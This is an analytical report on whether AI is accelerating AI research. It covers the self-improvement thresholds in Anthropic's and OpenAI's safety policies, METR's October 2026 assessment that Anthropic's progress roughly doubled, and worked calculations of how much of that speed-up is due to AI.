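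OpenAI therefore sets a much higher threshold than Anthropic but attaches a harsher consequence to crossing it. If both companies had a baseline of 14 ECI points a year, Anthropic's pace condition would require 28 and OpenAI's would require 70. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI has not defined what makes a research agent superhuman or which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. It adds that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for every tracked risk except self-improvement. These gaps matter because OpenAI itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold that would halt its own work.

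The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets separate levels for pace and automation. One level covers AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. At both levels, the framework calls for stronger security and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use.

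### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

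In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are consistent because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

By early November, Anthropic's own position had changed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, says its filing for a stock-market listing contains some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of such filings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its investigation of Anthropic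 or see the unredacted results. From the public version, she concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. METR had found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI was probably the main reason by October.

Cotra's reading is strongest on the cause of the doubling. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and METR thinks that AI probably accounts for most of it. The policy also allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet seen. Her reading is weaker on the rate, because METR used progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and that period may not include the fastest extended stretch before AI contributed much. The policy also requires that progress seem likely to accelerate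 further, which is a forecast. Cotra considers further acceleration a reasonable default expectation, but someone who expects a bottleneck could accept all her figures and still reject her conclusion.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The evaluators saw this evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The filing adds little, since companies tend to list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Given the evidence public in early November, METR's "plausible" is easier to defend than Anthropic's "not yet" from August or Cotra's "already".

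### How the baseline decides the answer

Suppose that before AI contributed much to its research, a company's best ECI score rose by 17 points in one year and 11 in the next, an average of 14 a year. Its score now rises by 27 points a year. Whether the pace has doubled depends on the reference period, because 27 is more than twice the second year's gain but less than twice the first year's gain or the average.

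| Reference period | Baseline (points a year) | Ratio of 27 to baseline | Rate needed to double | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower year | 11 | 2.45 | 22 | Passes |
| Both years | 14 | 1.93 | 28 | Fails narrowly |
| Faster year | 17 | 1.59 | 34 | Fails clearly |

Anyone who picks the reference period after seeing the figure of 27 can get either verdict. Anthropic's policy limits this choice by specifying the fastest extended rate as the baseline. If the company released three generations of models in its faster year, that year is the baseline, and the company is well short of doubling. If it released only two, the year is too short to count, so the baseline has to cover a longer and probably slower period. The result can therefore depend on the number of releases, which has nothing to do with how fast the technology improved.

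The shortfall at 1.93 is also within the measurement error. It amounts to one point a year, while the interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone was about seven points wide. A result like this is best described as "about double", without a judgment on whether it meets the threshold.

A baseline can also be wrong because AI was already helping. METR's reference period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, dates that *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also gives. The last eight months of that period came after February 2025, when Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code began to climb from a low level. If Claude had already sped up research in those months, the baseline is too high and the ratio understates the change. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it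 was. The public figures do not show which error is bigger.

A baseline that moves forward each year causes a different mistake. If the company gains 14 points one year, then 27, then 27 again, the ratio of each year's gain to the previous year's falls from 1.93 to 1. The alarm would stop even though progress was still nearly twice as fast as in the first year. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline in 2024.

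### What a crossing would imply

A doubling of pace alone does not amount to a singularity under any of the main definitions. In Anthropic's example, effective compute goes from growing 9-fold a year to growing 81-fold. If it stays at 81-fold, the growth rate has risen only once, and a logarithmic chart shows a straight line that bends at one point. Progress that would have taken ten years at the old rate now takes five. A company could get the same result without any self-improvement by raising the growth of its compute from 3-fold to 27-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3-fold.

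Such a doubling brings a singularity closer but is not itself one. If intelligence had been doubling once a year, Kurzweil's billionfold gain would take fifteen years at the doubled rate instead of thirty. Good and Vinge require machines that surpass people, and faster improvement does not by itself meet that requirement. Economists would need to see evidence in economic output.

| What happens | Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | Vinge's singularity | Economists' singularity | Compression (Chan and colleagues) |
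|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress doubles in pace and stays there | No | No | No | No; two years still take a full year |
| AI can do all AI R&D, but no faster than people | The mechanism, without the explosion | Only if AI also surpasses people in general | No | No |
| AI makes progress five times as fast for several months | Only if the gains take AI far beyond human ability | Only if AI also surpasses people in general | Not until output growth rises sharply | Yes; two years take about five months |
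| Progress keeps speeding up with staff and chips fixed | Yes, if it lasts until AI is far beyond human ability | Yes, once AI surpasses people in general | Not until output growth rises sharply | Yes, once the pace is high enough |

Anthropic's automation route could lead to the situation in the table's second row, because its policy would count AI researchers that cost nearly five times as much as people and work no faster. That would still be a major change, since Anthropic could add researchers by buying chips instead of hiring. But whether progress sped up would depend on how many AI researchers it could afford to run and how much compute was left for experiments.

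The length of a speed-up matters as much as its size. Six months at five times the old pace yields two and a half years of progress, which may or may not take AI far past human ability. A year at ten times the old pace yields a decade of progress. OpenAI requires its fivefold pace to be sustainable for several months. Anthropic sets a minimum length for the baseline but not for the new rate. A short burst could therefore meet Anthropic's doubling condition, and only the forecast of further acceleration would distinguish it from the start of an explosion.

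## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Anthropic's threshold requires a doubled rate of progress, so applying it means measuring that rate. The most thorough attempt is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only Anthropic and only well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and a clear test of success. Industry-wide scores suggest a smaller recent speed-up, after a larger one in 2024, before AI could do much research.

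### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it reviewed, which also includes measurements from the different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

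METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of their performance.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Globaia's summary, METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Outsiders can re-analyse the index scores METR plotted, but not the evidence to which METR gave the most weight.

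### What METR found

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
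| Overall judgment on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The confidence interval reflects only the noise in the scores under a single method of analysis. The choice of method matters more at the low end, where some reasonable choices give 1.1, which is almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgment also draws on the redacted evidence, and most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared that judgment.

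The 80% figure is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and extra help from AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without that help would be about 1.2, and the help would account for about 38% of current progress. METR calls the figure a guess with substantial uncertainty. It applies to the acceleration now under way, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

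Faster growth in training compute is the most obvious rival explanation, but METR is confident that it does not account for the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Cotra points out, however, that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's own researchers disagree about the cause. Of the eleven METR quotes, two mention hiring, one as the biggest factor, and another favours a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in the compute used for experiments brings AI's share below half. This dispute about causes does not change the size of the acceleration.

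### How to estimate a change of slope

An analyst starts with a score and a date for each model, then picks a date T at which the trend may have changed. The simplest model is two straight lines that meet at T:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here t is time in years, and the last term is zero before T. The slope is b points a year before T and b + c points a year after it, so the speed-up is (b + c) ÷ b. The analyst chooses a, b and c to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the lines and the scores.

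The speed-up is one uncertain slope divided by another, so its interval is usually lopsided. Suppose the earlier slope is 14 points a year, give or take 2, and the later one is 27, give or take 4. The central ratio is 27 ÷ 14, or 1.9, but it could be as low as 23 ÷ 16, or 1.4, or as high as 31 ÷ 12, or 2.6. METR's interval also extends further above 1.9 than below it.

Two fitted lines that meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so the jump appears as a steeper slope. The scores below are for an invented company that gains a steady 14 points a year, plus a permanent, one-time gain of 6 points from an unusually good model in month 6.

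| Months since October 2025 | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 130 | 137 | 144 | 151 | 154.5 | 164 | 167.5 | 171 |

With T at month 0, the best-fitting later slope is 21.2 points a year, 1.5 times the earlier one, even though the company never sped up apart from one good release. Fitting a separate line to months 6, 9 and 12 gives 14 points a year and a ratio of 1. Adding a term for a one-off jump to the formula also correctly gives a jump of 6 points and no change in slope.

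In real data, a jump is rarely this easy to distinguish from a steeper line. By month 18, the jump version predicts a score of 178 and the steeper line predicts 183. That five-point gap is smaller than the seven-point interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score, so it would take scores from several more models to tell the two apart.

If we choose T by trying every possible date and keeping the one with the biggest change, we will usually find a change even if the true trend is a straight line with noise. October 2025 is a reasonable date for Anthropic because there is also a visible break in the public scores around then. But it puts late 2025 in the later period, and METR thinks something other than AI was helping at the time. The ratio of 1.9 therefore measures the whole speed-up, including any part not caused by AI.

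### Which models and which tests

METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the figure of about 1.7 in the report Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Leaving these out would omit part of the frontier, since a company's staff can use a model for months before the public hears of it. METR dates an unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Older models have to be dated the same way, because public launch often comes later, and using launch dates for them would make the newer models appear to have arrived sooner after them and the slope look too steep.

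*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that two of the unnamed models on METR's graph share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair comes from the same underlying model. The scores within a pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If that is right, an analysis that treats such pairs as independent will understate the uncertainty.

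The choice of benchmarks is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's index combines internal and external tests, and its statistical method can score a model using results from only some of them, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. This allows comparisons between models that are years apart. It also means that a trend can shift when the mix of tests changes, or when scores from other companies' models change the estimated difficulty of each test.

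The biggest warning sign in the results is that the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the rise since then is an artefact and the true figure is closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing them on a common scale is misleading and the drop does not undermine the 1.9 figure. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

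### What public measures show

Epoch AI's tests from April 2026 are the most careful public attempt to detect an acceleration, though they mostly detect an earlier one. A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI judged its eight curves by how well they predicted new data. It fitted each curve to the early AI models, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four different ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress when nothing else has changed.

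Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate because several other curves that bend upwards fit the data nearly as well.

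The fourth measure, an index based on machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the analysis might have missed a real change. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the speed-up on the other measures extends to every kind of task.

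The latest scores are higher than the trend would predict. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 11 November newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 a year earlier, so the gain was 20 points in a year, or 1.4 times the earlier trend, which matches METR's figure for all developers. But a comparison of two models is much weaker evidence than a fitted line. Given the interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score, the gain could be anywhere from 15.6 to 22.5 points. Epoch AI's page *Our latest work* also records a change to the index's statistical model on 4 November, so scores from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable.

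A fair comparison of growth in time horizons uses doubling times. Anthropic cites a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, which makes the line on a logarithmic chart 1.75 times as steep. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at tenfold a year. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, which makes the line 1.9 times as steep as at seven months. These numbers are similar to METR's result for Anthropic, but they describe several companies and a change that began with reasoning models.

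The same post gives reasons for caution. Companies have been letting models do more computation per task, which may be lengthening horizons at a pace that can't last. The 80% horizon also seems to have stagnated after GPT-4, risen sharply as companies scaled up training on graded tasks, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. If so, a speedup that looks permanent on the 50% measure may be temporary on the stricter 80% measure. Testing newer models will not easily settle this, because METR is running out of hard enough tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in the rest of its title that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

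### A jump with Mythos, or a faster trend?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the obvious candidate for a one-off jump. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon afterwards, it fitted a line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it, within the margin of error. At that stage, a single strong model explained the data about as well as a faster trend did.

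Later models have weakened this explanation, though the jump remains. Mowshowitz concedes that from public models alone one could still argue for a jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress, but says the internal models rule this out. dprkay reached a more moderate conclusion by redrawing METR's graph with a jump at Mythos. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay placed the change of slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow researchers time to put it to use, the factor was 1.69.

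dprkay had an AI model make those rough refits from a published graph with large error bars. They suggest that a jump accounts for part of METR's 1.9, leaving a lasting increase to perhaps 1.6 or 1.7 times the old rate. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but a few months of data at the end of a series cannot establish that.

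The slope also depends on the model family. Among Opus models, the recent slope is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both trends cannot continue for long, or the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos ones. Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos outputs, so its slope is a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

### A late start with reasoning models

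A more serious challenge is that Anthropic's speedup, though lasting, repeats one the industry had already seen. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's best ECI scores separately. The industry's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because OpenAI's did. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not combine to make the frontier move four times as fast as before.

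The accepted cause of OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 was large-scale training of reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents, because they were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the same kind of training, a year later, should not also explain Anthropic's speed-up. This explanation would fit METR's view that something other than AI helped in late 2025, and would explain why the figure for all developers is lower.

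Two pieces of evidence count against nostalgebraist's explanation. First, METR thinks the cause has changed since late 2025 and that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace, though its reasons are redacted. Second, OpenAI also seems to have sped up a second time, which a late start at Anthropic cannot explain. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174 in November 2026, a gain of roughly 19 points a year compared with the 14-point trend. This calculation again rests on two models, so nostalgebraist's explanation is still plausible for the start of Anthropic's acceleration but looks weaker for its continuation.

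### Better at tests, or better at work?

A company that trains its models harder on the kinds of problems that appear in benchmarks can raise their index scores without improving them as much at other tasks. People also design new benchmarks around what is difficult for current models, which dprkay suggests may bias an index towards straight lines. The ECI and the time horizon are not fully independent evidence, since both rely heavily on programming tasks that companies train for.

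METR's second interpretation of the 1.4 figure, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, would count against this objection. But a comparison with competitors doesn't show whether Anthropic's tuning has increased since October 2025, which is what matters for a trend. A test that no company had trained for would be better evidence, and WeirdML, the closest to such a test, showed no acceleration as of April.

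METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so it does not claim that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at choosing research problems or managing a project. There is some evidence of rapid progress on vaguer work. Tom's Hardware reports that on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in Anthropic's records, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But without a figure for the previous six months, we can't tell whether progress sped up.

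### Anthropic's interest in the result

Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic reported those figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public. METR's involvement makes it less likely that Anthropic's commercial interest shaped the result. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

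Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Anthropic's incentives also conflict. Faster progress may attract investors, but a factor of two could push Anthropic past its own safety threshold and create extra obligations. If the company had wanted only to impress investors, it would have had little reason to say in August that the factor was still below two.

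The data are the weak point, because Anthropic ran the tests on its unreleased models, recorded the scores and decided which requests to grant. METR could question the people who produced the scores but did not reproduce the scores itself. A second team could do so by running the same models on tests Anthropic had never seen.

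## Estimating how much of the speed-up is due to AI

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can make their own estimates. They can start with how much AI helps a company's staff and calculate how much faster progress should be, or start with the measured speed-up and calculate how much AI must be helping. Either way, they have to separate several quantities that people often call "productivity".

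### From code to progress

Code output is the amount of code people produce. Hours saved is how much less time tasks take with AI than without it. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful research work people do. Overall progress is how fast models become more capable.

Suppose researchers spend half of each day coding and half on other work, such as planning and interpreting results. AI then makes them eight times as fast at coding but no faster at the rest. If they still split the day evenly, they produce eight times as much code. Without AI, a day of this new work would take four and a half days, with four spent on the code and half a day on the rest. But the work they used to do in a day now takes 0.56 of a day, so they are only 1.8 times as fast on those tasks. The estimated hours saved therefore depend heavily on whether we count the tasks researchers do now or the ones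 they did before AI.

Uplift lies between 1.8 and 4.5, because people write the most useful code first, so the extra code is worth less. The Cobb-Douglas formula, a common way to model this, raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If code and other work are equally important, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research.

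Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute a weight of 0.45. With these weights, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes algorithmic progress 2.8^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast. Redwood Research also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which don't speed up in this calculation. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 1.8 + ⅓, or 1.5, times as fast.

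| Quantity | Factor | Why it is lower than the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 | |
| Speed on today's tasks | 4.5 | AI doesn't help with half the day |
| Uplift | 2.8 | The extra code is less valuable |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.8 | Experiments also need compute |
| Overall progress | 1.5 | Larger training runs provide a third of progress |

An uplift of N here means that AI is as useful as having everyone work N times faster at everything, which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration. Having N times as many employees would be much less useful, because they would have to coordinate and some research steps have to wait for others.

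### The developer trial

The best-known measurement of hours saved comes from a trial with data from February to June 2025, in which METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. AI slowed the developers down by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The models in that trial are now long out of date, so it is mainly useful as evidence that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time to complete tasks with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

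These estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the other half. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the other half, the trial will show no saving. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time a task took from start to finish no longer measured how much work it required. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

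### What staff believe

Companies can ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work, but the answers are hard to interpret. METR found that a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

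Redwood Research guessed at the time that the uplift was about 1.55. By its formula, that makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, while an uplift of 4 makes it about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic itself thought in April that overall acceleration was well short of double. Its estimate had risen to at least 1.5 by late September, according to Mowshowitz.

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their estimate would fall from 4 to 2.8, but nobody knows whether the error carries over to other people and better models.

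Self-reports can also be too high because people count work they would never have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work. The company therefore gained the value of the fixes, which may be much less than the value of four years of an engineer's time. The wording of the March poll was meant to exclude such work, but respondents still had to imagine what they would have achieved without AI.

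### What usage figures add

Records of how much staff use AI do not rely on memory, but they mostly measure inputs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, up from around $1,000 at the start of the summer. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour. This ratio counts an hour spent on a dead end the same as an hour spent solving a problem, so it does not show that the agents did 3.1 times as much work as the humans.

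OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since its records began in January 2025. Its stock of compute had also grown significantly, so AI may not have caused the rise. A fall in requests for technical help is better evidence of AI's effect. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for support, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at sessions that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team replaced its sessions with work on other improvements. Agents seem to have taken over some work that colleagues used to do, but OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as usage.

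Anthropic has tried to measure the share of work that AI does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

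Having Claude rate its own role is a weakness, though consistently generous ratings would distort the level of its estimated role more than the trend. Even if the ratings are right, they leave the uplift very uncertain. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time before AI, and the work that Claude leads now takes people no time. If nothing else has changed, the uplift is 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. If the 64% of work on which Claude collaborates also goes twice as fast, the uplift is 2.4, and if it goes four times as fast, the uplift is 3.8.

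### Where agents still need people

Agents contribute least to deciding what research to do. When OpenAI sorted its agents' text by type of research activity, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. Agents also needed more guidance on longer tasks. Over six months, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required human intervention at least once. The success rate on such tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much human time agents save.

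Code that passes a test may not be good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software in a standard coding benchmark would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes written by recent agents. This March 2026 finding weakens inferences from benchmark scores more than inferences from Anthropic's code figures, because those figures count only code that the company merged.

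Patel argues that AI's weakness at open-ended research may matter less than it seems. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics, and replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research suits today's systems even better, because companies want methods that work and don't need a theory of why they do. This is plausible for improvements that a cheap experiment can test, but less convincing for choices that only a full-sized training run can check, since a company cannot afford many such runs.

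### Working forwards from code

Kwa (2026) estimates uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that new code is as concise and useful as old code, and that AI helps only with coding. Under these assumptions, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2.8, as in the example above. Kwa is a researcher at METR, but the argument is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

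One objection, based on Amdahl's law, is that the tasks AI doesn't speed up could limit the gain. If every hour of coding required an hour of other work, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output. Kwa replies that in that case researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, yet they merged eight times as much. Unless the extra code is nearly worthless, they must be able to replace some of the other work with code, for instance by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

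He then varies how easily code can replace other work. Let u be the speed-up in coding and σ a measure of how easily researchers can substitute one kind of work for the other. With half the time originally spent on coding, the uplift U and the rise in code output M are:

U = (½u^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

M = u^σ × U^(1−σ)

When σ is 0.5, substitution is hard, so an eightfold rise in code requires coding to be 23 times as fast. Researchers then spend only 17% of their time coding, and the uplift is 2.7. When σ is 2, substitution is easy, so the same rise requires coding to be only 4.8 times as fast. Researchers then spend 83% of their time coding, and the uplift is 2.9. The uplift barely changes because when substitution is harder, the speed-up in coding is larger but extra code is less valuable.

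The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. Redwood Research warned in October 2025 that AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code, and guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, objected to Kwa that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that about half of it might have very little value.

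The table below shows how these discounts affect overall progress, using the Redwood Research weights. The last column compares the result with METR's figure of 1.9 for the whole speed-up at Anthropic.

| Assumption about new code | Rise in useful code | Uplift | Overall progress | Share of the speed-up explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as old code | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 57% |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 37% |
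| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 23% |

These shares are well below METR's 80%, but the two are not directly comparable. The code figure is from the second quarter of 2026, while METR assessed the company in the autumn, when it had better models. Kwa's method also leaves out the help AI gives with planning, analysis and writing. Wordier code probably can't explain most of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of the merged code in late 2025, when the amount per person was 2.5 times the old level. It reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa's central estimate for uplift from coding agents is about 2.5.

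By the same reasoning, the 2.5-fold rise in code in late 2025 would have made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. This fits METR's view that other factors played a larger role at the start of the acceleration.

### Working backwards from progress

Cotra instead supposes that AI has doubled the pace of progress and calculates, in three steps, how large the uplift must be.

1. **Progress to algorithms.** She assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms must provide all the extra progress. If they used to provide two-thirds of it, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If they provided half, they must improve three times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
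2. **Algorithms to labour.** She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that AI has not increased the compute. Each then has a weight of 0.5, so the uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9.
3. **Harder ideas.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift must keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, she suggests, it may need to be about 10.

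To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose total research input (labour and compute combined) had to grow by 40% a year to hold the old pace. At 2.5 times the old pace, six months use up as many ideas as fifteen months did before, so research input must grow by 52% in those six months instead of 18%. That requires 1.29 times as much input as the old growth would provide. If all of the extra has to come from labour, with a weight of 0.5, the uplift must rise by a factor of 1.29², or 1.66, from 6.3 to about 10. If the faster pace lasts a whole year, it must reach 17.

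The answer depends much more on the weight given to labour. Redwood Research considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so the next table repeats the calculation for both ends of that range. The last column includes the invented 40%.

| Weight of labour | Uplift if algorithms improve 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast | 2.5× as fast, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
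| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 | 49 |

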